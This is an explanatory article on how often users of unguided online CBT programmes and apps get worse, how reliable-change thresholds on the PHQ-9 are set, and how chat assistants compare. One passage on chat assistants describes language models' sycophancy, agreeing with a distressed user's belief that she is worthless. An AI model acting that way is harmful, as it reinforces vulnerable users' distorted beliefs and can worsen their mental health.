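# Deterioration in unguided digital mental health programmes, and how chat assistants should be monitored for harm

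## What deterioration is, and why unguided programmes bear on chat assistants

In research on psychological treatment, deterioration is a rise in a person's symptom score larger than a stated threshold, whatever its cause. Psychologists have argued about it since the 1960s, when evidence began to suggest that a minority of people leave psychotherapy worse than they entered it. Some users of digital mental health programmes also end up worse. These programmes are self-help websites and apps that teach people to manage depression, anxiety and similar problems, and many run without human support. People now bring the same problems to chat assistants, which are conversational AI systems built on large language models, and usually nobody measures their symptoms.

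### The programmes

Most of the evidence comes from internet-based cognitive behavioural therapy (CBT). CBT is a structured treatment in which people learn to question unhelpful thoughts and change habits that keep a problem going, and the internet version delivers it as online lessons and exercises. A typical unguided programme for depression has five to eleven lessons, which the user works through alone. A service that helps with a lost password still counts as unguided, because nobody discusses the therapeutic content with the user. Before the first lesson and again at the end, the user fills in a symptom scale such as the PHQ-9, which has nine questions about depression and a total score from 0 to 27, with higher scores indicating worse symptoms. In trials, the second measurement tends to fall between six and sixteen weeks after enrolment.

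The guided version adds a person. Rozental, Andersson and Carlbring (2019), in *In the Absence of Effects*, describe the usual format as one lesson a week, with emailed feedback from a therapist replacing the conversation in a consulting room. The amount of contact varies. Ebert, Donkin and colleagues (2016), in *Does Internet-based guided-self-help for depression cause harm?*, pooled 18 trials of programmes lasting from four to thirteen weeks. In some, a therapist telephoned or wrote every week, while in others a coach commented on homework. In one Australian trial, regular contact stopped after the second lesson, and staff then responded when the user asked for help or when the user's scores worsened. For safety, the most important part of guidance is that somebody sees the user's scores while there is still time to act on them.

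Ebert and colleagues also argued that internet self-help might carry more risk than face-to-face therapy. The treatment may be too weak for a severely depressed person. The user may misapply a technique with nobody to correct it, or take failure at an exercise as further proof that nothing will help. Early signs of worsening are harder to spot at a distance, and a person busy with a programme may put off looking for other care. These were arguments about internet self-help in general, not findings, but each is a stronger concern when no therapist is involved.

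### The deterioration effect

In 1952 the psychologist Hans Eysenck argued that people in psychotherapy recover no more often than untreated people. The controlled studies of the period seemed to support him, though some of them were weak tests of psychotherapy. In the Cambridge–Somerville Youth Study, for example, ten therapists with no formal training worked with boys at risk of delinquency for up to five years, using whatever methods they thought best.

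Allen Bergin reopened the question in a 1966 review, as *Negative Effects From Psychological Treatments* (Barlow, 2010) recounts. He examined the spread of individual results in seven studies where treated and untreated groups had changed by about the same amount on average. Untreated people clustered around a modest improvement, while treated people ranged from marked improvement to marked deterioration. Bergin took this to mean that therapy had made some people much better and others worse, and that the two effects had cancelled out in the average. By 1971 he had counted thirty studies in which some treated patients deteriorated beyond what the comparison groups showed.

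The finding became known as a reply to Eysenck because it implied that therapy could do some people real good. Its other implication, that therapy could make some people worse, attracted less interest and had weaker evidence behind it. As Barlow points out, there was no statistical test at the time for a difference in spread, and no way to go back and learn who had got worse or why. Bergin noted that the groups in these studies often differed in severity from the start, and that people in control groups often found help elsewhere. May and Rachman objected that the pattern could not prove that therapy had caused the deterioration. Despite these problems, it remains true that a treatment can help people on average and still harm a few of them, and that a trial that publishes only group means will not reveal this harm.

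In the 1970s, Hans Strupp and Suzanne Hadley widened the subject beyond deterioration. They preferred the term "negative effects", which covered new symptoms, misuse of therapy and the pursuit of unrealistic goals as well as worsening of the original complaint. *Clinicians' Perspectives on Negative Effects of Psychological Treatments* (Bystedt, Rozental and colleagues, 2014) reports that they surveyed 150 researchers and clinicians, and that most of the 70 who replied thought negative effects were a significant problem. In Strupp and Hadley's 1977 model, the patient, the clinician and society may each judge the same outcome differently. For example, a patient may see learning to stand up to relatives as a success while the relatives do not. Mays and Franks later proposed "negative outcome" for a lasting decline in functioning, and said explicitly that the term did not imply the therapist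 was responsible.

Researchers were late to study the negative effects of internet programmes. Numerous trials had already shown that the programmes worked by 2014, when ten specialists agreed on a *Consensus statement on defining and measuring negative effects of Internet interventions* (Rozental, Andersson and colleagues). They told researchers to expect such effects and to look for them in every trial. Two years later, Ebert and colleagues still wrote that almost nothing was known about the negative effects of internet treatment for depression.

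### One user, four different things

Marta, an invented user, starts an eight-lesson unguided programme with a PHQ-9 score of 11 and finishes ten weeks later with a score of 18. The service counts any rise of six points or more as deterioration, so her seven-point rise qualifies regardless of what else happened in those ten weeks.

The programme *harmed* her only if it caused her to get worse. Establishing that would mean comparing her 18 with the score she would have had without the programme, which nobody can observe. Suppose she lost her job in week three. Without the programme she might still have reached 18, or she might have reached 22, in which case the programme helped her even though she deteriorated, a possibility that Mays and Franks raised for psychotherapy. Or losing the job may not explain her score. Perhaps lesson four asked her to plan some pleasant activities, she managed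 none of them, and she decided that even the standard treatment was no use to someone like her. In that case the programme did harm her. Her score is 18 in every case, which is why Rozental, Castonguay and colleagues (2018), in *Negative effects in psychotherapy*, caution that a statistically reliable worsening does not show that therapy caused it.

In week five Marta slips on an icy step, breaks her hip and spends three nights in hospital. This is an *adverse event*, meaning any unwanted health event during use, whether or not the product caused it. The hospital stay makes it a serious adverse event under the clinical-trial guidelines summarised in *Bridging the gap from medical to psychological safety assessment* (Taher, Bhanushali and colleagues, 2024). Her depression programme almost certainly didn't cause the fall, but the event is still recorded, because a provider allowed to omit events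 that seemed irrelevant would also omit harms it hadn't anticipated. Relatedness, meaning how likely it is that the product caused or contributed to the event, is judged afterwards. Of the experts Taher and colleagues polled, 94 per cent called that judgement paramount for assessing safety. If Marta also has her first panic attack in week seven, that too is an adverse event, and the PHQ-9 has no question that would detect it.

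Now suppose that Marta had finished at 10, one point below where she began. She would not have deteriorated, but she would have *failed to improve*, which is far more common than getting worse. In their 2019 analysis of 29 trials of internet-based CBT, Rozental and colleagues classified 26.8 per cent of 2,118 treated people this way. Some researchers count it as a negative effect, because ten weeks spent on something useless may have kept the person from a treatment that would have worked. But depression can also change without treatment, and for somebody who would otherwise have got worse, staying the same may be a benefit.

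### What a control group adds

Nobody can rerun Marta's ten weeks without the programme, so researchers randomly assign people to the programme or to a control group, which may go on a waiting list or get its usual care, and compare how many in each group deteriorate. Job losses, bereavements and the ordinary swings of depression should affect both groups about equally, so a difference larger than chance would produce can be attributed to the programme.

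Suppose 60 of 1,000 people deteriorate with the programme and 90 of 1,000 on the waiting list. The odds of deteriorating are 60 to 940 (0.064) with the programme and 90 to 910 (0.099) on the waiting list. Dividing the first figure by the second gives an odds ratio of 0.65. A value below 1 means that deterioration is less likely with the programme, and a value above 1 means that it is more likely. The ratio of risks is slightly different, at 6 per cent over 9 per cent, or 0.67, but the two ratios are close when the event is uncommon. Someone who saw only the programme group might well conclude from the 60 people who got worse that the programme was dangerous.

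Small trials cannot settle the question. If 6 of 100 people deteriorate in the programme group and 9 of 100 in the comparison group, the odds ratio is 0.65, but its 95 per cent confidence interval runs from 0.22 to 1.89. The data are therefore compatible with both a large protective effect and a near doubling of the odds. With the same rates and 1,000 people in each group, the interval narrows to between 0.46 and 0.91. Ebert and colleagues say that most trials are too small to study deterioration and that trial reports seldom state how many people got worse. To get around both problems, they used an individual participant data meta-analysis, which pools the original records of every participant across several trials.

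Even a large, well-run comparison gives only a net figure. The programme in the example might have prevented deterioration in 30 people and harmed nobody, or it might equally have prevented it in 50 and caused it in 20 others. In both cases the number who deteriorate falls from 90 to 60, and the odds ratio is the same. This is another form of Bergin's problem with averages, and it gives a provider reason to monitor individual users even after a reassuring trial.

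### Chat assistants and unguided programmes compared

A person who talks to a chat assistant about feeling hopeless is in some respects in the same position as Marta. Usually no clinician is watching, and one product serves so many people that even a rare problem can affect many of them. *A scoping review on the mental health harms of LLM-based chatbots* (Diel, Torous and colleagues, 2026) cites OpenAI's estimate that about 0.15 per cent of ChatGPT users, or more than a million people, show signs of severe mental distress, such as suicidal thoughts or delusions. This figure doesn't measure deterioration or harm, because it counts all users in distress, many of whom may have been distressed before they used the chatbot.

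Users of both kinds of product also select themselves, without a doctor assessing them or deciding that the product suits them. This complicates any comparison between heavy and light users. *It Is the Journey, Not the Destination* (2026), an article on chatbot safety, mentions survey data that link heavier chatbot use with poorer mental health, but people may well use an assistant more because they already feel worse. Trials of unguided programmes deal with this by randomising participants, but most use of chat assistants takes place outside any trial.

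The differences are larger, and nearly all of them make monitoring harder. An unguided programme has a fixed text, so a clinician can read all of it before release. Older, scripted chatbots were similar. Olisaeloka, Richardson and colleagues (2026) explain in *Safety Mechanisms and Risk Mitigation in Generative AI Mental Health Chatbots* that careful writing kept most of the technical risk of scripted chatbots manageable, whereas designers cannot fully anticipate a language model's open-ended output. Language models also tend towards sycophancy, meaning agreement with the user at the expense of accuracy or good advice. An assistant may go along with Marta's belief that she is worthless, which a CBT lesson would ask her to test. Because every conversation differs, two users of the same assistant may also receive quite different responses, so a single rate of harm is less informative for an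 assistant than for a course of eight lessons.

A chat assistant also has no set course. Marta's programme had a first and a last lesson, which fixed the dates of her two measurements, but conversations with an assistant may go on for a year or stop after an evening. *It Is the Journey, Not the Destination* describes a minority of users who drift over days or weeks towards delusion or a suicidal crisis, often with no single tipping point. A general-purpose assistant normally takes no baseline score, and deterioration as defined above cannot be established without one. If a user sends a despairing message, the deployer (the company or service that offers the assistant) can see that the user is unwell, but not whether the user was better or worse a month earlier.

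The lessons in an unguided programme also stay the same until somebody rewrites them, whereas a deployer may replace the model behind a chat assistant several times a year. Diel and colleagues note that OpenAI announced stronger safeguards for ChatGPT in October 2025, and that early independent analyses still pointed to risks associated with the update. A rate of harm measured on one model may be too high or too low for its successor.

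People also often come to chat assistants for different reasons than they come to programmes. Marta signed up for help with depression and expected questions about her mood. In the surveys that Diel and colleagues collect, between 24 and 48.7 per cent of users had turned to a language model for mental health purposes, so in each survey more than half had not. Someone who opens an assistant to draft a cover letter and is talking about suicide an hour later has not enrolled in a programme or agreed to fill in a scale. Much of the reported harm arises in this unstructured use of general-purpose assistants, but Diel and colleagues observe that earlier reviews mostly covered chatbots deployed as mental health tools, often under research conditions.

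Assistants made for mental health are more like Marta's programme. Their developers can take a baseline score, define a course of treatment and put a clinician on call, though few have done much of this. Olisaeloka and colleagues reviewed 21 studies of such assistants and found that most had at least one built-in technical safeguard, but that human oversight was limited and systematic monitoring of adverse events was sparse.

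## Deciding whether one person has got worse

Marta's service treats a rise of six points on the PHQ-9 as deterioration. Its choice of threshold largely determines how many of its users appear to get worse. Researchers most often set the threshold with the reliable change index, which Neil Jacobson and Paula Truax published in its standard form in 1991. The index is a person's change in score divided by the measurement error expected in such a change. It is meant to exclude changes that the questionnaire's imprecision alone could produce.

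### The calculation

Someone who fills in the PHQ-9 twice in a few days will probably get slightly different totals, even if their depression has not changed. The reliable change index is based on classical test theory, which treats every observed score as a true score plus a random error. *Reliable change and the reliable change index* (Blampied, 2022) uses this theory to derive the threshold for reliable change from two inputs. One is the standard deviation (SD) of scores before treatment, which describes how widely people differ. The other is the test–retest reliability (r), the correlation between repeated scores from people who have not changed, where 1 would mean no error. In trials of unguided depression programmes, the PHQ-9 has had an SD of about 5.4, and a common value for r is 0.84.

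1. *Error in one score.* With a reliability of 0.84, error makes up 16 per cent of the variance. The standard error of measurement is SD × √(1 − r), or 5.4 × 0.4 = 2.16 points.
2. *Error in a change.* A change contains the errors of two scores. Their variances add, so the error grows by a factor of √2, to 3.05 points.
3. *The threshold.* If errors follow a normal distribution, 95 per cent of the changes that error alone produces lie within 1.96 times this figure in either direction. That gives 1.96 × 3.05 = 5.99 points.

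The threshold is 1.96 × SD × √(2(1 − r)). PHQ-9 totals are whole numbers, so the smallest rise that qualifies is six points. Marta's index is 7 divided by 3.05, or 2.29, which is above 1.96. Many papers also use the name "reliable change index" for the threshold in points. Jacobson's first version, in 1984, lacked the √2, and Evans (2025), in *Modelling the CTT RCI (Reliable Change Index)*, credits two other psychologists with adding it two years later. Without the √2, the threshold would be 4.2 points, and a five-point rise would count.

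Blampied works through 25 cases on a scale with a threshold of five points. Eight people's scores rose, but only three rose enough to cross the threshold. Blampied calls smaller changes in either direction "indeterminate", which is a better word than "unchanged" because a small observed change doesn't prove that the person stayed the same.

### Why the threshold moves

On the Beck Depression Inventory, which runs from 0 to 63, trials of unguided programmes have had an SD of 14.4 and a reliability (r) of about 0.93, so the same formula gives a threshold of 10.6 points. In their 2016 analysis of guided programmes, Ebert and colleagues used 7.63 points, which would correspond to an SD of about 10.4 at the same reliability. A person whose score rises from 20 to 29 has therefore deteriorated by Ebert's threshold but not by the 10.6-point threshold, and anyone comparing guided with unguided programmes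 has to allow for this difference. *Internet-Based Cognitive Behavioral Therapy for Psychological Distress Associated With the COVID-19 Pandemic*, a small pilot trial, used an even lower threshold of 6.09 points. Rozental and colleagues calculated a separate threshold for each of their 29 trials.

The pilot trial also used a different kind of reliability, Cronbach's alpha, which measures how closely the answers to different questions agree at a single sitting. Alpha is popular because it needs only one round of questionnaires, but it tends to be higher than test–retest reliability, which lowers the threshold. *Effects of a Self-Guided Transdiagnostic Smartphone App on Patient Empowerment* (Kerber, Beintner and colleagues, 2023) gives an alpha of 0.89 for the PHQ-9. Using 0.89 in the formula instead of 0.84 lowers the threshold from 6.0 points to 5.0.

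In *Comparison of false positive and false negative rates of two indices*, Ferrer-Urbina, Pardo and colleagues (2023) simulated groups with no average change and estimated reliability from internal consistency. In their smallest groups, with normally distributed scores, the index flagged between 14 and 30 per cent of people as changed. They had expected about 5 per cent, although their cut-off of 1.65 in either direction should flag about 10, and the excess is still large. They prefer the Hageman–Arrindell method, a more complicated index that also uses the reliability of the change scores and produced fewer false positives. With test–retest reliability, people may really change between the two sittings, which makes the estimate of r too low and the threshold too high. Blampied regards the choice of coefficient as unresolved and asks researchers to state and justify theirs.

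There is also a dispute about which SD to use. Evans objects to borrowing it from another sample, because the threshold's 5 per cent error rate depends on the spread of the scores being analysed. His simulation shows that using the sample's own SD needs care. He created a population in which nobody truly changed, then removed the lowest quarter and the highest tenth of first scores, as a service with entry criteria might do. The SD fell by nearly half, and so did the threshold he recalculated from it, but the questionnaire remained as imprecise as before. On his figures, about 12 per cent of these unchanged people would cross the upward threshold. However, he kept the old reliability, which also falls when everyone in a group has similar scores. A provider should take the SD and the reliability from the same group of people.

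The best evidence on the PHQ-9 itself is *Minimal detectable change of the Patient Health Questionnaire-9, Patient Health Questionnaire-8* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a meta-analysis of 94 studies and 42,548 people. It found a threshold of 5.72 points, using the same formula under another name. That supports the six-point rule used by the UK's NHS Talking Therapies programme, which had never published an analysis to justify it. But Wang and colleagues had to use alpha, and only 10 per cent of their participants had major depression. The threshold rose by 0.40 points for every ten-percentage-point increase in the share of people with major depression, so it would be a little over seven in a group where half had it. The prediction interval for a new setting runs from 4.00 to 7.44. A cautious service could adopt the upper end, and Marta's seven-point rise would then not count as deterioration.

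### Rival rules

The simplest alternative is to count any rise of one point or more. This misses almost nobody who has got worse, but about four in ten people with no true change would be counted by chance. The choice can alter a study's conclusion. *Modifiers of effectiveness and deterioration, and prognostic factors of adherence*, a 2026 analysis of internet programmes for depression around childbirth, found no clear reduction in reliable deterioration (odds ratio 0.80, 95 per cent interval 0.49 to 1.32). When the researchers counted any increase instead, they concluded that participants in the programmes were less likely to get worse than the control group. The risk ratio printed beside that conclusion is 3.12, which is consistent with it only if the control group's risk was divided by the programme group's, the reverse of the usual order.

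Another approach uses the minimal important difference, the smallest change that a patient would think worthwhile. Researchers usually estimate it by comparing changes in score with patients' own reports of change. Wang and colleagues cite two British studies of the PHQ-9, one of which found a difference of 3.7 points and the other between 1.7 and 2.4, depending on how severe the symptoms were at the start. Both studies asked about improvement, so using their figures for deterioration assumes that people notice getting worse at the same point as they notice getting better. *Monitoring depression treatment outcomes with the patient health questionnaire-9* estimated the familiar figure of five points as two standard errors of measurement, so it describes the questionnaire's precision rather than what patients think matters. It is also smaller than the reliable change threshold, which equals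 2.77 standard errors of measurement.

Percentage thresholds come from research on improvement. In the United States, the National Committee for Quality Assurance counts a fall of at least half in the PHQ-9 score as a response to treatment. A similar rule for deterioration, such as a rise of 30 or 50 per cent, works badly at both low and high starting scores. For someone who starts at 2, a single point is a 50 per cent rise. Someone who starts at 19 or above cannot rise by 50 per cent, because the scale stops at 27.

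Two more invented users show how much the rules' results can differ. Tomasz begins with almost no symptoms, and his score rises from 4 to 7. Ines begins severely depressed, and her score rises from 22 to 26.

| Rule | Marta, 11 to 18 (+7, 64%) | Tomasz, 4 to 7 (+3, 75%) | Ines, 22 to 26 (+4, 18%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any rise of one point | Worse | Worse | Worse |
| Minimal important difference, 3.7 points | Worse | No | Worse |
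| Minimal important difference, 5 points | Worse | No | No |
| 30% increase | Worse | Worse | No |
| 50% increase | Worse | Worse | No |
| Reliable change, 6 points | Worse | No | No |
| Reliable change, cautious version, 8 points | No | No | No |

Either percentage rule would count Tomasz, whose symptoms are still mild, as having deteriorated, but not Ines, who is one point from the top of the scale.

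### False alarms and missed cases

The reliable change threshold allows for error in both directions, so about 2.5 per cent of people with no true change will cross it upwards. Among 10,000 such users, about 250 would appear to have deteriorated. Evans's untrimmed simulation gave a similar rate, 2.6 per cent.

Missed cases are more common. McAleavey (2024), in *When (not) to rely on the reliable change index*, concludes that the index is "rarely the best available method". The article's supplement calculates that, with a threshold of 5.2 points on the PHQ-9, the index would detect a true change of three points 21 per cent of the time, five points 48 per cent, and eight points 86 per cent. It is therefore slightly more likely to miss a true worsening of five points than to detect it. The supplement also gives a 93 per cent probability that an observed four-point rise, such as Ines's, reflects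 a true worsening, if nothing else is known about the person.

In an earlier letter, *One in five, not one in 17, youth patients deteriorate during psychotherapy*, McAleavey (2022) applied the same reasoning to a whole group. A meta-analysis of psychotherapy for depressed young people had found reliable improvement in 54 per cent and reliable deterioration in 6 per cent. If changes in score follow a normal distribution, those two percentages determine its mean and spread. McAleavey subtracted the variance due to measurement error and estimated that about 19 per cent of the patients had truly got worse. In the control groups, the same method raised the figure from 13 per cent to 36 per cent. These estimates depend heavily on the assumption of a normal distribution, and they include people whose depression worsened by a trivial amount. Even so, the rate of reliable deterioration clearly does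 not include everyone who got worse. McAleavey also objects to calling such deterioration "clinically significant", since the index tests only whether the true change was zero, not whether it mattered.

**Ceiling effects.** Ines's first score was only five points below the maximum, so she could not have met the six-point rule however much worse she got. If baseline scores in a service resemble those in trials of unguided programmes (mean 14.2, SD 5.4), about 9 per cent of users start at 22 or higher and have the same problem. Trials often avoid it by excluding such people. Kerber and colleagues, for instance, excluded anyone with a PHQ-9 score above 19 from their trial of MindDoc, an unguided app. Everyone in that trial had room to worsen by six points, but a provider can learn little from its results about users like Ines.

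**Regression to the mean.** An unusually high first score probably contains some upward error, and an unusually low one some downward error, so second scores tend to be closer to the average. With a reliability of 0.84, a person's distance from the group mean shrinks by about 16 per cent even if nothing has changed. In a group with a mean of 14.2, that would account for 1.6 of Tomasz's three points. The same effect predicts a fall of 1.2 points for Ines, which makes her rise harder to dismiss.

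Real swings in mood add to the effect, because people tend to look for help when they feel worst. Someone whose usual score is 12 might sign up in a bad week at 17 and later settle at 20. They would then be eight points above their usual level, but the service would record a rise of only three. A control group corrects the comparison between groups, because its members also signed up at a low point, but it cannot reveal any one person's usual score.

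Comparing only two scores can miss a deterioration between them. If Marta's score had risen to 20 in week five and returned to 12 by week ten, she would have counted as worse only under the one-point rule. The MindDoc app asks its users questions up to three times a day, but the trial measured outcomes in separate surveys at the start, after eight weeks and after six months, so it could have missed a crisis in week three. The date of the second reading also matters. Rozental and colleagues cite a study of internet treatment for social anxiety in which 69.9 per cent of people had not responded to it halfway through, compared with 32.3 per cent at the end. Averaging extra readings also reduces error. If Marta's service averaged two scores at the start and two at the end, and their errors were independent, the threshold for counting her as worse would fall from 6.0 points to 4.2.

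### Which rule for which purpose

The reliable change index remains the sensible default for publishing a rate or comparing a programme with a control group, despite its critics. Most earlier studies used it, and false alarms should affect both groups about equally. Because it misses so many true changes, a report should also give the proportion of people whose scores rose at all and, if possible, the full distribution of changes.

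When deciding whom to contact, a provider can accept many more false alarms if the only consequence is a message asking how the person is. At 67 per cent confidence, Wang and colleagues' method gives a threshold of roughly a three-point rise. Nearly one in five people with no true change would receive an unnecessary message, but the service would find many more of those who had got worse. It should also follow up anyone who scores 20 or above, whatever the change, because any rule based on change will fail for people near the top of the scale. Blampied warns against altering or ending anyone's treatment based on the index alone.

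Once there is good reason to think a change is real, a minimal important difference helps in judging whether it matters, though a service in touch with the user can ask them instead. There is little reason to use percentage rules for deterioration.

A provider should choose its rule before looking at the data, and publish the formula, the SD, the reliability and the source of each. It should also state how it handled missing scores. In the pilot trial with the 6.09-point threshold, one of the 26 people in each group deteriorated. Another six in the treatment group and three in the control group never returned the final questionnaire, and the researchers counted all nine as unchanged. If one of those six had deteriorated, the treatment group's deterioration rate would have doubled.

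## How often users of unguided programmes get worse

*Is self-guided internet-based cognitive behavioural therapy (iCBT) harmful?* (Karyotaki, Kemmeren and colleagues, 2018) pooled individual participant data from 13 randomised trials of unguided programmes for depression. About 6 per cent of users had deteriorated by the end, compared with about 9 per cent of people in control groups. On average, the programmes seem to prevent more deterioration than they cause. But some users may still have got worse because of the programme, and more than a quarter of users never gave a final score.

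### The main estimate

Karyotaki and colleagues found 16 eligible trials and obtained data from 13, which took place in Australia and five European countries. The other three had not published deterioration rates, so it is unknown whether including them would have changed the result. Most participants were recruited from the community, often through advertisements, rather than through clinics. Their average age was 42, and two-thirds were women. In the trials that used the PHQ-9, the average starting score indicated moderate depression. One trial had given therapeutic support to everyone who scored above 9 on that scale. The researchers excluded those 634 people, which limited the analysis to unguided use but also removed that trial's more depressed participants.

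That left 2,220 people with access to a programme and 1,585 in control groups. The controls were on a waiting list, had their usual care, received no treatment, or were given an "attention placebo", an activity that takes up similar time without the therapeutic content. Between 6 and 16 weeks after enrolment, 5.8 per cent of the programme group and 9.1 per cent of the controls had deteriorated beyond the reliable change threshold, which the researchers calculated separately for each trial. The odds ratio was 0.62, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 0.46 to 0.83. About one fewer person deteriorated for every 30 who had access to a programme.

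The direction of this result doesn't depend on the threshold. When Karyotaki and colleagues counted any rise of at least one point as deterioration, 26.2 per cent of programme users had got worse, compared with 35.3 per cent of controls. The result also doesn't seem to depend on one or two unusual trials. The researchers calculated an odds ratio for each trial and pooled the results, which again gave 0.62, with no measurable variation between trials beyond what chance would produce.

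They then checked whether a programme might be riskier for some people. Age, gender, education, employment, relationship status, anxiety and initial severity made no clear difference to the result, and neither did the type of control group or the method of recruitment. This is limited reassurance, because only 276 people deteriorated in all, and comparisons between subgroups are much less precise than comparisons between whole groups. If the odds ratio had been 0.46 in one half of the participants and 0.83 in the other, the programme would have cut the odds of deterioration by more than half in the first group but by only a sixth in the second. Judging by the width of the published interval, a difference that large would only just have reached statistical significance.

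Users who completed more lessons also deteriorated about as often as users who completed fewer. But the estimate is so imprecise that finishing every lesson, compared with finishing none, could have halved the odds of deterioration or doubled them.

### Apps and newer trials

Apps have a similar rate. Linardon, Fuller-Tyszkiewicz and colleagues (2024), in *Systematic review and meta-analysis of adverse events in clinical trials*, pooled 13 groups of people using mental health apps and found that 6.7 per cent deteriorated, with an interval from 4.3 to 10.1 per cent. The odds ratio against control groups was 0.79, with an interval from 0.62 to 1.01. These data fit anything from a substantial protective effect to practically none, so they are less conclusive than the paper's statement that the rates did not differ between app and control groups. The gap between 0.79 and the 0.62 for unguided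 depression programmes could be due to chance, so the two analyses do not conflict. The 2026 analysis of programmes around childbirth gave a pooled estimate of 0.80, with a wider interval.

The larger problem with the app figures is that only 55 of the 171 trials Linardon and colleagues identified reported on adverse events, and many of those gave too little detail to judge the risk. If researchers are more likely to publish a deterioration rate when it is low, the pooled 6.7 per cent is an underestimate. Karyotaki and colleagues largely avoided this problem because they had the original scores and could count deterioration themselves.

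The trial of MindDoc, a self-guided app, suggests that an early advantage may not last. Kerber and colleagues randomly assigned 1,045 adults to the app plus usual care or to usual care alone, with access to the app after six months. They counted participants as having deteriorated if their PHQ-9 depression score rose by more than the minimal important difference. After eight weeks, 7.9 per cent of the app group and 13 per cent of the control group had deteriorated, a difference of borderline statistical significance. After six months, the figures were 9 and 10.1 per cent. On an anxiety scale, the six-month rate was slightly higher in the app group, at 16.1 per cent against 15 per cent.

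By then 59.7 per cent of the app group had stopped answering, compared with 41.2 per cent of the controls, so the fading may be real or may reflect who was still answering. The two groups' average depression scores also converged, so a real fading is more likely. The main pooled estimate for depression cannot be used to tell which, because it includes only scores taken within 16 weeks of enrolment.

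The newest trial for social anxiety is *Unguided bibliotherapy and digital self-help interventions based on cognitive behavioural therapy* (Matsumoto, Hamatani and colleagues, 2026). It randomly assigned 252 Japanese university students to a self-help book, a digital programme or a waiting list. The researchers defined deterioration as a rise of at least 28 per cent on a social anxiety scale, and found no clear difference between the groups at five weeks, three months or six months. At three months the rate was 9.4 percentage points lower with the digital programme than on the waiting list, but the confidence interval ran from 21.2 points lower to 2.4 points higher. A smaller trial, *Effectiveness of Unguided Internet-Based Cognitive Behavioral Therapy for Subthreshold Social Anxiety Disorder*, used the same definition. Two of its 31 programme users got worse, compared with 9 of 38 controls,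 but this difference could also be due to chance.

Small trials with several arms produce oddly high and oddly low deterioration rates. In *USleep*, a trial of audio features in an app for working adults with poor sleep, 5 people (4.7 per cent) deteriorated in one app group and 1 (0.9 per cent) in another, compared with 1 (1.0 per cent) in the control group. Another workplace study, *Feasibility and Preliminary Efficacy of Web-Based and Mobile Interventions*, found that stress had reliably worsened for 8.9 per cent of people in one programme and 1.1 per cent in another, compared with 4.3 per cent in the control group. It would probably be wrong to conclude from these numbers that one programme is dangerous or that the other is protective.

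There is almost no evidence on unguided programmes for children and adolescents. *Internet- and mobile-based anxiety and depression interventions for children and adolescents* (Dülsen and Baumeister, 2024) reviewed 17 trials and found only two without human guidance. One tested an online CBT course in Hong Kong secondary schools, and the other a spirituality-based programme in Canada. Neither published a deterioration rate. The three trials that published one all included weekly chat sessions with a person, so their rates (between 0 and 3 per cent in the programme groups) are weak evidence about a teenager using an app alone.

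### Why control groups differ so much

The best-known figures on internet-based CBT as a whole come from the 29 trials that Rozental and colleagues pooled. *Internet-Delivered Cognitive Behavioral Therapy for Generalized Anxiety Disorder in Nationwide Routine Care* summarises them: 5.8 per cent of treated people deteriorated, against 17.4 per cent of people on waiting lists. The treated rate matches the one for unguided depression programmes, but it does not describe people working alone. Rozental told the medical news outlet The Hospitalist that such treatments "include limited access to a therapist". The control rate is nearly double the 9.1 per cent that Karyotaki and colleagues found. Because the treated rates are the same, the control groups account for the whole difference between the apparent two-thirds reduction in deterioration in Rozental's figures and the reduction of about a third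 in Karyotaki's.

Deterioration rates in other control groups vary just as widely. They were 1.0 per cent in *USleep* and 24 per cent in the smaller social anxiety trial. Karyotaki and colleagues cite a meta-analysis that found a rate of 12 per cent in usual care for depression. *The effects of psychological treatments of depression in children and adolescents*, the 38-study meta-analysis that McAleavey re-analysed, reports 13 per cent.

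Some of this spread comes from how deterioration was counted. The 24 per cent figure depends on a percentage rule, which counts small rises in people with low starting scores, while *USleep* used a cut-off that its researchers called the most conservative available. The participants also differed. Rozental's trials covered several disorders, and an anxiety disorder may follow a different course from depression. People who enrol during a bad spell tend to improve with or without treatment, which lowers the deterioration rate in control groups, whereas people with mild symptoms have more room to get worse. Longer trials also allow more time for events such as a job loss or a bereavement.

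In the app trials, Linardon and colleagues estimated that about three-quarters of the variation in deterioration rates between groups of app users reflected real differences, not chance. The share was zero for the odds ratios, which compare app users with control groups. A deterioration rate from one population is therefore a poor benchmark for another, while the comparison with a control group seems to carry over better. A provider that finds 5.8 per cent deterioration among its own users has not shown that its service is as safe as the programmes in the trials, because only 3 per cent might have deteriorated without it.

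Being on a waiting list may also make some people worse. Someone who expects a programme in six months may put off looking for other help, or may be discouraged at being assigned to wait. Researchers sometimes add to the delay, as when Matsumoto and colleagues asked their waiting-list group not to seek face-to-face CBT or other information about social anxiety during the trial. If waiting does harm people, the control rate overstates how many would have deteriorated had they never heard of the programme, and the programme looks more protective than it is. Suppose that waiting had doubled the rate in Rozental's control groups, from 8.7 to 17.4 per cent. Treatment would then have cut deterioration by two-thirds compared with waiting, but by only a third compared with never having heard of the programme.

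Being on a waiting list could also protect people, since the promise of help and regular contact with researchers may keep their spirits up. The available comparisons don't favour either view. Karyotaki and colleagues found no clear link between the type of control group and the size of the difference, but with 13 trials divided among several types, they could have missed one. The 12 per cent rate under usual care is higher than the 9.1 per cent in their mixed control groups, which is not what we would expect if waiting lists were especially harmful. A trial could test this by assigning some people to a waiting list and others to no treatment and no promise of it.

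### What a lower average leaves open

A programme can lower the deterioration rate and still harm people, as the section on control groups explained. The published rates set limits on how many. Every participant belongs to one of four types, according to what would have happened to them with the programme and without it:

| Type of person | If the programme harmed nobody | If it harmed 2% | If it harmed as many as possible |
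|---|---|---|---|
| Would deteriorate either way | 5.8% | 3.8% | 0% |
| Would deteriorate only with the programme (harmed) | 0% | 2.0% | 5.8% |
| Would deteriorate only without it (protected) | 3.3% | 5.3% | 9.1% |
| Would not deteriorate either way | 90.9% | 88.9% | 85.1% |

In the programme group, 5.8 per cent of people deteriorated. They include those who would have deteriorated either way and those whom the programme harmed. In the control group, 9.1 per cent deteriorated, including those who would have done so either way and those whom the programme would have protected. Randomisation should give both groups the same mix of people, so the protected outnumber the harmed by 3.3 percentage points (9.1 minus 5.8). The data do not determine either share separately, and every column of the table would produce the same trial results. The share harmed must lie between zero and 5.8 per cent,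 because the programme cannot have harmed more people than deteriorated while using it.

The right-hand column is hard to believe because the programme would have to protect everyone who was going to deteriorate and make a completely different set of people worse. A small amount of harm is much more plausible, and it could still matter in a product with many users. If the programme harmed 1 per cent of a million users, that would be 10,000 people, and readers could not detect this from the published odds ratio.

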